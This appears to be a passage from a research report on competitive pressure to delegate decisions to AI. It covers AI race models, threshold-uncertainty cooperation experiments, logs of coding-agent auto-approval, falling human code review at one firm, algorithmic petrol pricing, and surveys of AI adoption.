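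In this model, taxing profits or paying everyone a basic income doesn't change a firm's incentive to automate one more task, but taxing each automated task by the loss it causes other firms does. The amount of over-automation depends heavily on the basic version's assumption that owners spend none of their income on the sector's goods. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas relax this assumption and report that some over-automation remains.

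### Races with a winner

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) models a different kind of competition, in which several teams race to build the first powerful AI system. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its system then works with a probability equal to its safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. The larger μ is, the more skill matters relative to cutting corners. Teams also have a level of enmity, e, which is 0 if they don't mind who succeeds and 1 if a rival's success is as bad for them as a disaster.

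If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each of n teams chooses a safety level of μ/(e × n), capped at 1. When μ and e are both 1, two teams choose 0.5, which gives a 50% chance of disaster, and five teams choose 0.2, which gives 80%. If the two teams learn both capabilities, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to about 67%, because the leader cuts safety to stay ahead when it sees that its rival is close behind.

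This is consistent with the example of the hundred firms, because the teams learn about their rivals, not about where the danger lies. In practice, it may be hard to provide one kind of knowledge without the other. A public register of firms that operate without human sign-off would help a ministry see how far delegation had gone, but it would also show each firm which rivals had stopped checking.

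The race has a single winner whose system alone can cause the disaster, so it is closer to Yudkowsky's single launch than to a distributed attempt. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) also models a race for one large prize, but its racers copy whoever is doing well instead of calculating the best response. Unsafe racers move s times as fast as safe ones, but with probability p they suffer a setback that wipes out their winnings. Racers of the same type share the prize, and an unsafe racer beats a safe one.

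When the prize is close, the smaller gains along the way matter little. If all racers are unsafe, they win s times as fast but keep the prize only with probability 1 − p. They would therefore be better off all being safe if s × (1 − p) is less than 1, which for s = 1.5 means p above about 0.33.

Safe behaviour spreads by copying only if the risk is higher than that. Across two races, one against a safe opponent and one against an unsafe opponent, a safe racer wins half a prize. An unsafe racer wins one and a half, and wins it faster, but may lose it to a setback. Safe behaviour has the advantage only if 3 × s × (1 − p) is less than 1, so p must be above about 0.78. When p is between 0.33 and 0.78, racers tend to become unsafe even though they would all do better if they were all safe. This range grows with more racers, because the chance that at least one of them is unsafe and wins is higher.

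Han and colleagues conclude that forcing racers to be safe would do harm when p is below 0.33, and that governments should encourage more risk-taking in some long races. But they measure welfare by what the racers earn, and in the main model a racer that has a setback loses only its own winnings. In a critical try, people outside the race would also bear the loss. The model is therefore more useful for showing how unsafe behaviour spreads than for deciding how much risk to allow. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) have since tested a version of the model on people in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*.

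### Firms that copy each other

Copying would also undermine the hundred firms' restraint, even if everyone knew that the threshold was 60. With 60 checks removed, firms without a check earn 1 and the rest earn 0, so a firm that copies its more successful rivals becomes the 61st to remove its check and triggers the collapse. Afterward, firms without a check are at −49 and those with one are at −50, so removal still looks like the better policy. Comparing firms doesn't reveal the harm because the collapse lowers every firm's payoff by the same amount.

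People who copy a successful user of AI may not know the strategy they are copying. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) models 512 users who choose AI assistants by imitating users with higher payoffs. They can share which model they use, what attitude they gave it and roughly how satisfied they are, but not the strategy it follows, which they often don't know themselves.

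*Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (2026) models people who choose AI agents to act for them. Their choices determine how common each type of agent becomes. The agents affect what people can do and what they earn, which changes how common different moral preferences are in the population. Delegation could therefore change how a society behaves even though no individual's moral preferences change.

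*The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (Hila, 2026) describes "delegation lock-in", in which careful users can be drawn into delegating because they would be at a disadvantage once most others do. In its equation, the benefit of delegating is the quality of the result divided by the effort, plus a bonus that grows with the number of people who delegate. As an invented example, suppose careful checking gives a quality of 10 for an effort of 5, a ratio of 2, while delegating gives 8 for 2, a ratio of 4. If widespread delegation let errors build up until the quality of delegated work fell to 5, its ratio would still be 2.5, even before the bonus. People would keep delegating although the results were half as good as those from careful checking.

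Hila doesn't estimate these quantities from data, so the equation shows that lock-in is possible but not how likely it is. Hila describes another stable outcome, in which a minority of users who care about accuracy or understanding keep checking.

Delegation can support restraint. Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026), in *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*, review work on a game in which a group must reach a shared target or risk a loss. In one evolutionary model of this game, the best long-run strategy was to choose a ready-made agent to play on one's behalf. A likely reason is that people who delegate can't change course when others disappoint them, so the choice works as a commitment. Similarly, a wholesaler with human sign-off locked into its system couldn't drop it after a bad week's sales.

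### Promises, contracts and repeated dealings

The hundred firms cannot talk to each other, sign contracts or respond next year to what a rival did this year. Talking would help them most if they knew the threshold, because they could agree on which 60 would remove the check, and no firm would gain by breaking that agreement. If the threshold could be anywhere from 0 to 99, a firm that broke its promise would gain 0.5. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas likewise find that no voluntary agreement among their firms would enforce itself. Hila is more hopeful about small groups, where an open discussion can make people feel bound by what they said.

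A contract with a penalty of more than 0.5 would solve the problem if courts enforced it and competition law allowed it, but each firm would still prefer to stay out while the other 99 signed. The firms could prevent this by agreeing that the contract takes effect only if all hundred sign. A firm that refused would then end at −49 with everyone else, instead of 0. However, a single firm could then block the whole contract, either out of stubbornness or because it wanted to be paid for its signature.

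Firms that deal with each other repeatedly could also show restraint without a contract, provided that they can see each other's removals and have time to respond before the collapse. Each firm could keep its check on the understanding that if one firm removes its check, all the others will do the same. A firm tempted by a gain of 0.5 would then expect to lose 49 soon afterwards. But carrying out this threat would bring about the collapse that all the firms want to avoid. When 99 firms discover that one has cheated, they can either make the collapse certain or accept a 1% chance of it. They would probably accept the 1% chance, and the next firm that considered cheating would know that.

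## Experiments on shared thresholds, racing and delegation

The hundred firms in the model cared only about their own expected earnings. Real people often give up money to help a group, but they also misjudge odds and copy each other, so they may not behave as the model predicts. Economists and psychologists have tested parts of the model by giving volunteers real money that they could lose. Most of this research was about climate change, but the volunteers faced the same kind of choice as the firms. Each could pay for some shared protection, as a firm does when it keeps a human check, and everyone lost if the group paid for too little.

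### How much uncertainty it takes

In Barrett and Dannenberg's *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), players put poker chips into a common pool, and everyone suffered a loss if the pool was below a threshold. Science News' *Game theory suggests current climate negotiations won’t avert catastrophe* reports that groups almost always succeeded when they knew they needed 150 chips. When the researchers instead drew the threshold at random from between 100 and 200 after the chips were in, players had a reason to cheat, and cooperation collapsed. Uncertainty about the size of the loss did not have this effect.

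In *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals, and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, Hurlstone, White and Newell later combined these results with those of a 2014 follow-up. They put the average chance of avoiding the loss at 85% when players knew the threshold and close to zero when it could be anywhere from 100 to 200.

Barrett and Dannenberg designed the follow-up to find out how much uncertainty makes cooperation break down. They recruited 500 students in Magdeburg and put them in groups of ten. Each student had €11 to spend on chips and another €20 that she could lose but not spend. Her first ten chips cost 10 cents each and the next ten cost €1 each. Every chip bought paid 5 cents to each member of the group, but if the group bought fewer chips than the threshold, every member lost €15. If each student bought 15 chips, each ended with €32.50. If nobody bought any, each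 ended with €16.

Under the rule from the previous section, the widest range that still allows cooperation is the loss divided by what a player gains by holding back. Here the loss was €15, and a student gained 95 cents by not buying an expensive chip, after subtracting the 5 cents it would have paid her. Cooperation should therefore fail once the range is wider than about 16 chips.

| What students knew about the threshold | Groups that avoided the loss | Students who bought at least as many chips as they had pledged |
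|---|---|---|
| It was 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| It was between 145 and 155 | 4 of 10 for certain, and the other 6 with a chance of at least 30% | 80% |
| It was between 140 and 160 | None | 55% |
| It was between 135 and 165 | None | 46% |
| It was between 100 and 200 | None for certain, though one had a 7% chance | 18% |

Widening the range from 10 chips to 20 was therefore enough to take groups from a good chance of escape to none. It also changed how students used their pledges. Before buying, each student proposed a target for the group and announced how many chips she would buy herself, but neither was binding. Students mostly used pledges to tell the others what they were going to do when the range was narrow, and to get the others to buy more when it was wide.

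The students were more generous than the theory predicts, which is that they would buy nothing in the three versions with the widest ranges. But much of this generosity cost them little. In the widest version, most students bought either no chips or only the ten that cost 10 cents. Hurlstone and colleagues also mention another experiment by Barrett and Dannenberg, in which people contributed more when there was an uncertain threshold than when there was none. In the theory, a very uncertain threshold is equivalent to smoothly rising harm, so the fear of a catastrophe seems to increase contributions by itself, though not by enough to prevent the catastrophe.

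These results support the model more strongly than one might expect from a game that students played for a few euros. But the groups were small, and each student could change the total by up to 20 chips, twice the width of the range in which groups still did well. The model showed that the ten thousand wholesalers would have to know their threshold far more precisely relative to the total.

### Odds that nobody knows

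Barrett and Dannenberg told students the range of possible thresholds and that every value in it was equally likely, which is more than anyone could tell the wholesalers. In *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game*, Dannenberg, Löschel and colleagues (2011) came closer to the wholesalers' position by also hiding how likely each value was.

Three hundred students received €40 each and played in groups of six. In each of ten rounds, a student could put €0, €2 or €4 into a common account. If the account was below the threshold at the end, each member of the group lost 90% of their remaining money. All the groups that knew the threshold was €120 reached it. The other groups knew that it lay between €0 and €240, and only some of them knew how likely each value was.

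In one version with hidden odds, the researchers sent a student to another room and asked her to spread 50 balls over a blank grid however she liked. Her arrangement set the odds, but she didn't know what the balls were for, and the researchers didn't look at the grid. They wanted to imitate dangers that nobody understands better than the people who have to decide.

Groups generally contributed less under uncertainty, and contributions were especially low and erratic when members weren't told the odds. Groups coped better when members showed early that they were willing to contribute and shared the cost evenly. The wholesalers would find this difficult, because nobody has even a range for the danger threshold in a real economy, and a firm that keeps its human check usually can't show this to ten thousand others or see whether they are doing the same.

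### A warning halfway through

People might learn more about the threshold as they get closer to it. Hurlstone and colleagues tested whether learning more would help, using almost the same game with 240 people at the University of Western Australia, who each had $40. Some groups knew that the threshold was $120, while the rest knew only that it was between $0 and $240. After the fifth round, some of the uncertain groups received a surprise warning that narrowed this range. For ten groups, the new range was $84 to $156, which removed 70% of the uncertainty. For another ten, it was $108 to $132, which removed 90%.

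The weaker warning had no clear effect. Groups that received it contributed an average of $109, compared with $101 for groups that received no warning, and the difference in the second half of the game could easily have been due to chance. The more precise warning raised the average to $124, slightly above the $119 contributed by groups that knew the threshold from the start.

A rough calculation shows why precision mattered. Suppose a group has contributed $120 and one member has $20 left, of which she will lose 90%, or $18, if the group fails. Contributing another dollar raises her chance of keeping that $18 by 1/24 after the precise warning, which is worth 75 cents, and by 1/72 after the weaker one, which is worth 25 cents. The dollar costs her about 55 cents on average, because she would have lost 90 cents of it anyway if the group failed. So only the precise warning gave her a selfish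 reason to contribute more.

The precise warning clearly led people to pay more, but it is less certain that it prevented disasters. With the precise warning, 70% of groups reached $120, compared with 30% without a warning, but with only ten groups in each version the difference isn't statistically significant. After allowing for the range of possible thresholds, Hurlstone and colleagues estimated the average chance of avoiding the loss at 61% with the precise warning and 42% without one. That difference isn't significant either, though they think a larger experiment would probably have shown a real one.

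Groups also aimed at the middle of the range. After the precise warning, a total of $132, or only $22 per member, would have made them completely safe. Just two of the ten groups reached that total. Most contributed about $20 per member, which left roughly an even chance of disaster. This may be a reasonable gamble when a player has $20 left to lose. It would be a bad habit to bring to a critical try, though people might be more careful with more at stake.

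Encouragingly, uncertainty did less damage in this ten-round game than in Barrett and Dannenberg's single-round one, even though the range was wider. The two games differ in several ways, but a likely reason is that players could see what the others had paid after every round and respond to it. Firms that make delegation decisions over several years also have time to respond to each other, but they would need to see what the others were doing.

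### When the danger is closer than expected

In that experiment, the warning confirmed that the threshold was about where players had expected. A warning might instead reveal that the danger is closer than they thought. Hurlstone, White and Newell tested that case in 2026 in *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points*, with 750 online volunteers in groups of five. Each player had 40 tokens, worth 50p each, and could contribute 0, 2 or 4 in each of ten rounds. As before, players lost 90% of their remaining tokens if the group missed the threshold.

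The experiment had six versions with 25 groups each. In the two versions with a warning, players believed for five rounds that the threshold was between 50 and 150 tokens, with an average of 100. They then learned that it was close to 150. The table gives the share of groups whose contributions reached 100 and 150 tokens, regardless of the threshold the computer eventually drew.

| What players knew about the threshold | Reached 100 tokens | Reached 150 tokens |
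|---|---|---|
| It was 100 | 100% | Not compared |
| It was between 50 and 150 | 80% | Not compared |
| It was 150 | Nearly all | 64% |
| It was between 100 and 200 | Nearly all | 28% |
| Between 50 and 150, then a warning that it was between 135 and 165 | 90% | 28% |
| Between 50 and 150, then a warning that it was between 145 and 155 | 100% | 36% |

(The 90% must be a mistake, because it isn't a possible share of 25 groups. The significance test that the paper reports fits 24 groups out of 25, or 96%.)

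Uncertainty about the threshold did not always reduce contributions. When the average threshold was 100, groups that didn't know the exact threshold contributed about as much as groups that did, though they may have been slightly less likely to reach 100. When the average was 150, uncertainty reduced both contributions and success. Hurlstone and colleagues suggest that uncertainty had little effect on contributions at the lower average because the range of possible thresholds was narrower than in earlier ten-round games.

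Knowing where a danger lies helps less when avoiding it takes most of what people have. Groups that knew for certain they needed 150 tokens still failed about a third of the time. Success was worth much less to them than to groups that needed 100. To reach 100, each player had to give up 20 tokens and kept £10, compared with the £2 she would have kept if nobody had contributed and the group had failed. To reach 150, she had to give up 30 tokens and kept only £5. If she gave up 30 and the group failed anyway, she kept 50p.

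The warnings led groups to contribute much more in the second half, and almost all of them passed the old target of 100. But they were not detectably more likely to reach 150 than groups that had faced a range of 100 to 200 from the start.

Part of the explanation is that five players could add at most 100 tokens in the last five rounds. A group that had spread a target of 100 evenly over the game had 50 tokens when the warning arrived, so it could reach 150 only if every player contributed the maximum in every remaining round. Even then, if the threshold was between 145 and 155, its chance of avoiding the loss was only slightly better than even. Groups seem to have started somewhat faster, since their early contributions were consistent with about 60 tokens, but to reach 150 they still needed 90 of the possible 100. Passing the old target of 100 took only another 40, which was easy once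 players were aiming higher.

A group with 50 tokens had therefore lost any chance of complete safety before it knew it needed it. This was a small point of no return, and it came from an ordinary decision to contribute in equal instalments. The wholesalers lose their means of response in a similar way when their experienced clerks leave.

Players made new pledges after the sixth round began and before they contributed again. These new pledges predicted their groups' total contributions, but the pledges they had made at the start didn't. Hurlstone and colleagues conclude that countries should have to renew their climate commitments when a warning arrives. They also doubt that warnings as precise as those in the experiment will be available until a threshold is very close. Barrett and Dannenberg had similarly argued that early warnings tend to come late.

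### Racing against one rival

The threshold games leave out competitive pressure. A player who keeps her money is better off by that amount, but she takes nothing from the players who contribute, and they have no customers to lose. Each token contributed also brings the group a full token closer to safety. In the terms of the ten-thousand-firm case, every abstention is a refusal, because no rival makes up for it. Restraint is therefore easier in the laboratory than it would be for the wholesaler who lost 800 orders by bringing back sign-off.

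Fernández Domingos and Han reintroduced competition by pairing participants in a race to develop an AI system. Each participant chose repeatedly between Safe and Unsafe development. Safe moved a participant forward one step, while Unsafe moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds, and each round after that had a 20% chance of being the last.

A participant who won or tied could still suffer a setback. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which she had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version. For example, someone who chose Unsafe in six rounds out of ten under the 90% maximum had a 54% chance of a setback if she won or tied.

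Fernández Domingos and Han publicly registered their predictions before collecting the data, which makes it harder to select a favourable result afterwards. They expected people to choose Unsafe less often under a 90% ceiling than under a 60% one. They also expected people's attitudes to risk, measured with a separate task, to predict their choices. The data supported neither prediction. Participants often chose Unsafe even when the ceiling was 90%.

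The researchers then looked for other patterns, and the clearest was that participants responded to their rival's choices. The odds that a participant would choose Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had chosen Unsafe in the previous round as if the rival had chosen Safe. Participants who began with Unsafe were also more likely to choose it later.

The evidence about falling behind is weaker, although the paper's title says that it drives unsafe development. Among participants who had just played Safe against a Safe rival, those who were further ahead were less likely to switch to Unsafe. This effect is barely significant in an analysis that accounts for first-round choices, and not significant in one that doesn't. Among participants who had just played Unsafe against a Safe rival, the same estimates suggest that being ahead made them slightly more likely to play Unsafe again,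 if it had any effect. Position in the race also depended partly on earlier choices, since participants got ahead by playing Unsafe. The experiment gives only tentative support for the idea that people cut corners when they fall behind, though the idea seems plausible.

Fernández Domingos and Han conclude that policy should concentrate on reducing competitive pressure. They may well be right, but their experiment can't show it, because the competition was the same in every version and only the risk changed. Testing the conclusion would require adding a version in which coming second carried a smaller penalty.

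They also built an evolutionary model to see which behaviour would spread if people tended to copy successful players. It has four types of player. One always chooses Safe and another always chooses Unsafe. The other two respond to the rival's last move, one opening with Safe and the other with Unsafe. When success strongly influences what people copy, players who always choose Unsafe do best under the 10% ceiling. Responsive players who open with Unsafe do best under the 60% ceiling, and responsive players who open with Safe do best under the 90% ceiling.

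This shows how an unsafe opening could spread without anyone being especially fond of risk. But in the version of the model that best fits the participants' behaviour, success has a much weaker influence and there is more random switching between types. No type dominates as clearly in that version, so much of what people did looks like noise.

The biggest difference between this race and a distributed attempt is that a setback in the race hurt only the participant who had taken the risk. A rival's recklessness could harm someone who always chose Safe only by making her lose. With a shared catastrophe, people might take more care because they would be endangering others, or less because their own caution would protect them less. The race results do not show which effect would be stronger.

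The race is a better guide to the earlier steps of the refrigerator-parts owner. Her own software could ruin her, but she could also lose business by supervising it too closely. If people in her position respond mainly to what their rivals do, telling her that her main competitor has gone back to reading contracts may change her behaviour more than telling her that the software is riskier than she thought.

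### Handing the choice to software

In all these games, people made every choice themselves. With delegation, a player chooses how her software will behave, and the software then makes the moves. She might instruct it to cooperate more than she would have herself, because she decides before anyone has annoyed or tempted her. Or she might find it easier to be selfish when a machine does it for her. Han and colleagues list as an open question whether delegating to AI agents makes people more or less cooperative and honest.

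Their review describes older experiments in which researchers placed very simple programs among human players. In one, a few programs that behaved randomly helped people in a network coordinate. In another, programs that always cooperated helped sustain cooperation among people who might otherwise have stopped cooperating. In some mathematical models, a small number of unconditional cooperators can also be enough to sustain cooperation, though this depends on how strongly people copy those who succeed.

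These results are encouraging if somebody can add cooperative software to a market. A ministry, for example, might run some purchasing systems of its own that never cancel orders automatically. But the researchers chose how the programs behaved, whereas a wholesaler would choose her own program and is likely to pick one that wins orders. Han and colleagues also point out that researchers usually model artificial agents as independent, though real ones may belong to the same company or act for the same interest group. Ten thousand purchasing systems that run on one vendor's model could all cooperate or all defect, which is a different situation from having a few cooperative programs among many people.

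The threshold games suggest when delegation might help. Suppose five players in the 2026 experiment had each used a program that contributed 2 tokens every round and couldn't be changed. With a known threshold of 100, they would have reached it exactly, and nobody could have backed out in the ninth round. This is the advantage of commitment mentioned in the previous section. But if the players had been warned halfway through that the threshold was between 145 and 155, the programs would still have stopped at 100 and failed for certain. The people who actually received that warning had some chance of success because they could change their contributions.

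A more flexible program might avoid this problem but create another. Suppose two owners each tell their software to copy the other's last move. If both programs start with Safe, they stay there. If one starts with Safe and the other with Unsafe, they swap moves every round for as long as the game lasts. Each then plays Unsafe half the time, although neither owner asked for a race. A program that occasionally played Safe after the other's Unsafe move would break the pattern, but its owner would have to think of this in advance and trust that her rival wouldn't exploit it.

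This arithmetic describes invented programs, which follow simpler rules than AI agents based on language models do. The simulation in the previous section, in which 512 users copy each other's choice of AI assistant, allows for more complicated agents. But its users are simulated too, so it can't show what real owners would ask for, or whether they would take back control after a warning.

### An experiment that would combine them

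In both the threshold games and the race, people responded less than one might expect to how bad the harm was. Uncertainty about the size of the loss made no difference to Barrett and Dannenberg's groups in 2012, and a ceiling of 90% instead of 60% made no detectable difference in the race. People responded more to what other players did or had just promised to do and, in the threshold games, to precise information about where the danger lay. This pattern matters for a distributed attempt, but the two kinds of game are too different for it to be more than a loose resemblance. The experiments with simple programs add only that some of the other players could be artificial.

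None of these experiments lets people delegate decisions to software while they compete for business and a shared danger grows. Such an experiment would not be very hard to run. Ten players could each manage a small shop for twenty rounds, choosing in every round whether to approve orders by hand or let software do it. The software would handle more orders, taking the extra ones from players who still approved theirs by hand. If too many shops were relying on software when a shock arrived, all ten players would lose most of their earnings. A player who used the software for five rounds in a row could not go back to approving orders by hand.

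The most informative version would change one feature at a time. In some groups, the extra orders would come from new customers, so a player who held back would lose nothing to her rivals. If these groups delegated much less, that would be direct evidence that competitive pressure matters, and the difference in total delegation would show how much rivals make up for it when one player holds back.

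In other groups, the software would occasionally depart from its owner's instructions. Comparing these with groups whose software was perfectly faithful would test the disagreement between Critch and Christiano on a small scale. If faithful software made collapses rare, that would be good evidence for Christiano's side. If groups collapsed about as often with either kind of software, it would be much harder to maintain that alignment solves most of the problem.

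A third set of groups could have a software adviser that showed every player how close the group was to the threshold. In each round, these groups would also vote on a rule requiring everyone to approve orders by hand. The votes would show whether players acted on the adviser's warnings, as sceptics of gradual disempowerment expect, and whether they did so before too many of them had lost the ability to go back.

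We would still learn little about thousands of firms over several years from ten people playing for an hour, and researchers would have to set the gains and losses without knowing the real ones. Hurlstone and colleagues acknowledge the same difficulty in relating their tokens to degrees of warming. But they recruited 750 people for £6 each plus whatever the players kept, so a study of this kind is clearly feasible.

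## Records and surveys of how firms and people delegate

Researchers can record every choice in a laboratory game. In real firms, the people who hold records of delegation usually sell AI or have bought it, and few of them set out to measure how much people check the AI's work. They know how many people opened a program or how much text it wrote, but these figures measure use, which can stay the same while delegation changes a great deal. The refrigerator-parts owner, for example, was using AI both when she read every contract and when she read only summaries of deals that already bound her.

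### Letting the agent run

Coding agents leave better records than most AI systems. They write software and run commands on a user's computer, and many ask permission before they act unless the user turns on automatic approval. Anthropic sells a coding agent called Claude Code, and its study *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users turned on full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and highly experienced users in more than 40%.

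Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for newer users, so they had not simply stopped paying attention. They seem to have moved from approving actions in advance to stepping in when something looked wrong. That may be a sensible way to supervise, and it may catch more mistakes than approving every action by rote. But it works only while the user is watching, and no one can tell from a log of approvals and interruptions whether the user was. Some of the difference may also come from who keeps using the agent, since people who distrusted it from the start would be less likely to reach 500 sessions.

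These figures come close to measuring delegation itself, but they are much less informative about the kind of delegation that could do widespread harm, because programmers can test code before they use it and restore the old version if it fails. Tomašev and colleagues argue that how much authority to hand over should depend, among other things, on how easily someone can verify a task and how far they can undo it. They contrast drafting an email with sending one and class financial trades as irreversible, a category that would also include a wholesaler's cancelled order.

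*Who's in Charge?* draws on another kind of Anthropic record, about 1.5 million conversations with its assistant Claude. The researchers used automated classification to look for potentially disempowering conversations, which could lead users to hold false beliefs, make value judgements that weren't really their own, or act in ways that didn't fit their values. Severe cases occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand, though they were more common when people asked about personal matters such as relationships. Users tended to rate potentially disempowering conversations more favourably than others.

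One in a thousand is a low rate, but it would still mean a thousand such conversations in every million. The favourable ratings seem more worrying, because they suggest that people may not notice this kind of loss while it is happening. Competitive pressure probably explains little of it, since someone who asks an AI assistant what to write to her boyfriend and sends the answer word for word would not lose business to a competitor by writing the message herself.

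Anthropic has a stake in both sets of results, since it sells the products and controls the records. It also published some findings that don't make its products look good, which is some reason to trust its reporting, but outsiders can't check the logs.

### Review at a firm that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) draws on a much fuller record from a single company, an anonymous, mid-sized software firm with several hundred engineers. The firm paid for AI coding tools and did not limit how much anyone used them. In June 2025 its chief technology officer emailed the engineers to set a goal of doubling their productivity within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which a colleague traditionally reads before someone merges it into the main version.

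The researchers followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Active developers averaged 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. Very little of the increase came at the time of the email. A developer's output rose by about 12% when she started using AI, then kept rising as she used it more. After adjusting for changes that affected everyone in the same month, He and colleagues estimated that AI use was associated with a gain of about 46%, though they are more confident of its direction than its size.

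The number of pull requests at the company grew even faster, to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. The share reviewed by automated AI rose from about 19% to 84%.

Shares understate the change because the total was also growing. The table converts them to approximate counts for every 100 pull requests the company handled in early 2025, assuming all the comparisons start from that period.

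| | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| With any human review | 89 | 211 |
| With a written comment from a human reviewer | 39 | 65 |
| With no human review | 11 | 99 |

So people reviewed more than twice as many pull requests as before, and the number that nobody reviewed still rose ninefold.

The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout the period, while the number she approved without comment roughly doubled. Reviewers could do the same amount of careful reading every month while it covered a shrinking share of the company's work. Much of the loss of checking didn't require anyone to decide to stop checking, whereas most of the accounts earlier in this report imagine someone who makes that decision. Late in the period, the company took a more deliberate step and began to send pull requests through AI review and automatic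 approval.

Among pull requests by the same author in the same month, those that the company labelled as AI-written were no less likely to get a human review. They drew about 9% more human comments after the target was set, and took about 20% longer to get from first review to merging. These comparisons don't support the idea that reviewers had come to trust AI's work and approved it with little scrutiny. They suggest that the shortage of reviewers affected human and AI work alike. The evidence is only correlational, since the researchers don't know how the company attached its labels, and by the end about 90% of pull requests carried them.

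He and colleagues found no sign that the missing reviews caused a sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. But these measures miss undiscovered defects, service failures, and code that will be hard to maintain. A flaw that AI had copied into hundreds of changes could go unnoticed for years. The wholesalers' millions of satisfactory orders had the same weakness as evidence, because they showed only how the systems performed on ordinary days.

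The company supplied the data and took no part in the analysis. He did the work at Carnegie Mellon University and has since moved to Microsoft, which sells AI coding tools. The data are private, so outsiders can't check them, and the firm is unusually enthusiastic about AI. He and his colleagues treat the gain in output as closer to an upper bound than an industry average. The fall in human review may also be unusual, although any firm whose output grows faster than its staff will have less staff time to review each piece of work.

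This record measures delegation better than any other discussed here. It is much weaker evidence about competitive pressure, because the pressure it documents came from an executive. The paper doesn't establish whether he was worried about rivals, and it links mandates like his to the large payoffs that industry leaders promise. His pressure also left developers some choice. All 564 developers in the main analysis faced the same target, but 113 never adopted the two AI tools that the researchers tracked.

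Employees elsewhere may have less choice about using AI. He and colleagues mention that Shopify, an e-commerce company, made effective use of AI a basic expectation of every employee, and that Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, dismissed engineers who did not adopt AI tools. If an engineer loses her job for not using AI and her replacement uses it for everything, her abstention has not reduced total delegation.

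### Two petrol stations

A record from one firm can't reveal harm that depends on what its rivals do. Assad, Clark and colleagues found evidence of such harm in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2024), a study of German petrol stations. Software that sets prices automatically became widely available in 2017. Stations have to report every price change to a public database, but the economists couldn't see which stations had bought the software. They inferred adoption from sudden changes in behaviour, for example when a station started to change its prices far more often and respond much faster to its rivals.

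For fuel stations with no local competitor, adopting a pricing program made no clear difference to margins (the gap between what a station charges for fuel and what it pays). Where two stations competed, margins showed no clear change if only one adopted a program, but rose by more than a quarter if both did. The rise took about a year to appear, which fits the idea that the programs gradually learned not to undercut each other, though nobody had access to the programs to confirm it.

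Suppose two stations in a town each earn 8 cents a litre, and would each earn 10 cents if both used the software. The first owner installs it and still earns 8 cents, so a regulator running a pilot at her station would conclude that the software is harmless. When the second owner installs it, margins rise to 10 cents, and his decision seems to have caused the harm. But if he had installed it first, his decision would have seemed harmless. The extra 2 cents come from both stations using the software, so testing either station alone would not reveal them.

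The problem would also be hard to see in a national average at first. If stations adopt at random, both stations in a two-station town will have the software in 1% of such towns when 10% of stations have adopted, 25% when half have, and 81% when 90% have. If harm requires three rivals to adopt, it occurs in only one town in eight at 50% adoption. People who watched the early stages could therefore gather a lot of reassuring evidence about software that would later cost drivers a good deal of money.

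This is evidence that decisions can be harmless one by one and harmful together, which is one part of the argument about distributed attempts. It supports the rest of the argument less well. The station owners gained and their customers lost, so the owners had no reason to want joint restraint. The harm was also easy to reverse in principle, since an owner can switch the software off and set prices herself. And the study measures whether stations used pricing software, not how often a person overrode it or why the owner bought it.

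The pattern may not be general, either. In *Competition in Pricing Algorithms* (2023), Brown and MacKay studied online shops that sold allergy medicines and could update their prices at different speeds. They showed in a model that automated pricing can raise prices even if the programs never learn to collude. A slower shop has less reason to cut its prices when it knows that a faster rival can respond within the hour. By this reasoning, a single fast adopter may be enough to change a market. A regulator would then have a better chance of catching the effect early, provided it looked at the rival's prices as well as the adopter's.

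### What surveys ask managers

Surveys cover far more firms than any of these records, but most measure AI use rather than delegation. He and colleagues cite a 2026 survey by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, in which more than 70% of developers said they used AI every day. They also cite a 2025 Google report that put adoption at 90%. Google sells AI tools, and developers are unusually keen users of them, so neither figure is much evidence of how a typical wholesaler uses AI.

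The US Census Bureau asks a broad sample of businesses whether they have recently used AI. The consultancy McKinsey, which earns fees by helping companies adopt AI, asks managers how far they have got with it, including with agents. Both surveys can show AI spreading from one kind of business to another, but their headline figures don't measure how much of the AI's work people still check. All ten thousand wholesalers were using AI to draft their orders before any of them dropped human sign-off, so an adoption survey would have put them at 100% in both the first year and the fifth.

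Motives for adopting AI are harder to study than its use. If a manager says that she adopted AI because of her competitors, she may mean that she saw a rival do something clever and copied it, or that she would have preferred to keep a person in charge but could not do so and still compete with rivals that were handing control to AI. Only the second meaning points to a coordination failure, and a survey that lists "competition" as a single reason will not distinguish the two.

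A better question would be conditional, such as "Would you bring back human approval of large orders if your main competitors had to do the same?" If 60% of wholesalers said yes to this and only 5% said they would do it alone, that would be fairly direct evidence of a coordination failure. If hardly anyone said yes to either, the owners would prefer automation, and a rule that bound everybody would be imposed on them for the sake of others. Some managers would blame their rivals for a choice they were glad to make, so it would help to compare their answers with what they did when a rival changed course. In the race experiment, a rival's unsafe move made people more likely to follow, but the players were not managers and had no customers.

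### What 272 experts expect

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed people who study or manage AI risks. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and revise their answers. The panel had 272 members from 37 countries and went through three rounds between September and November 2025. For each of 24 risks, experts who knew the subject estimated how likely various levels of harm were over the next five years.

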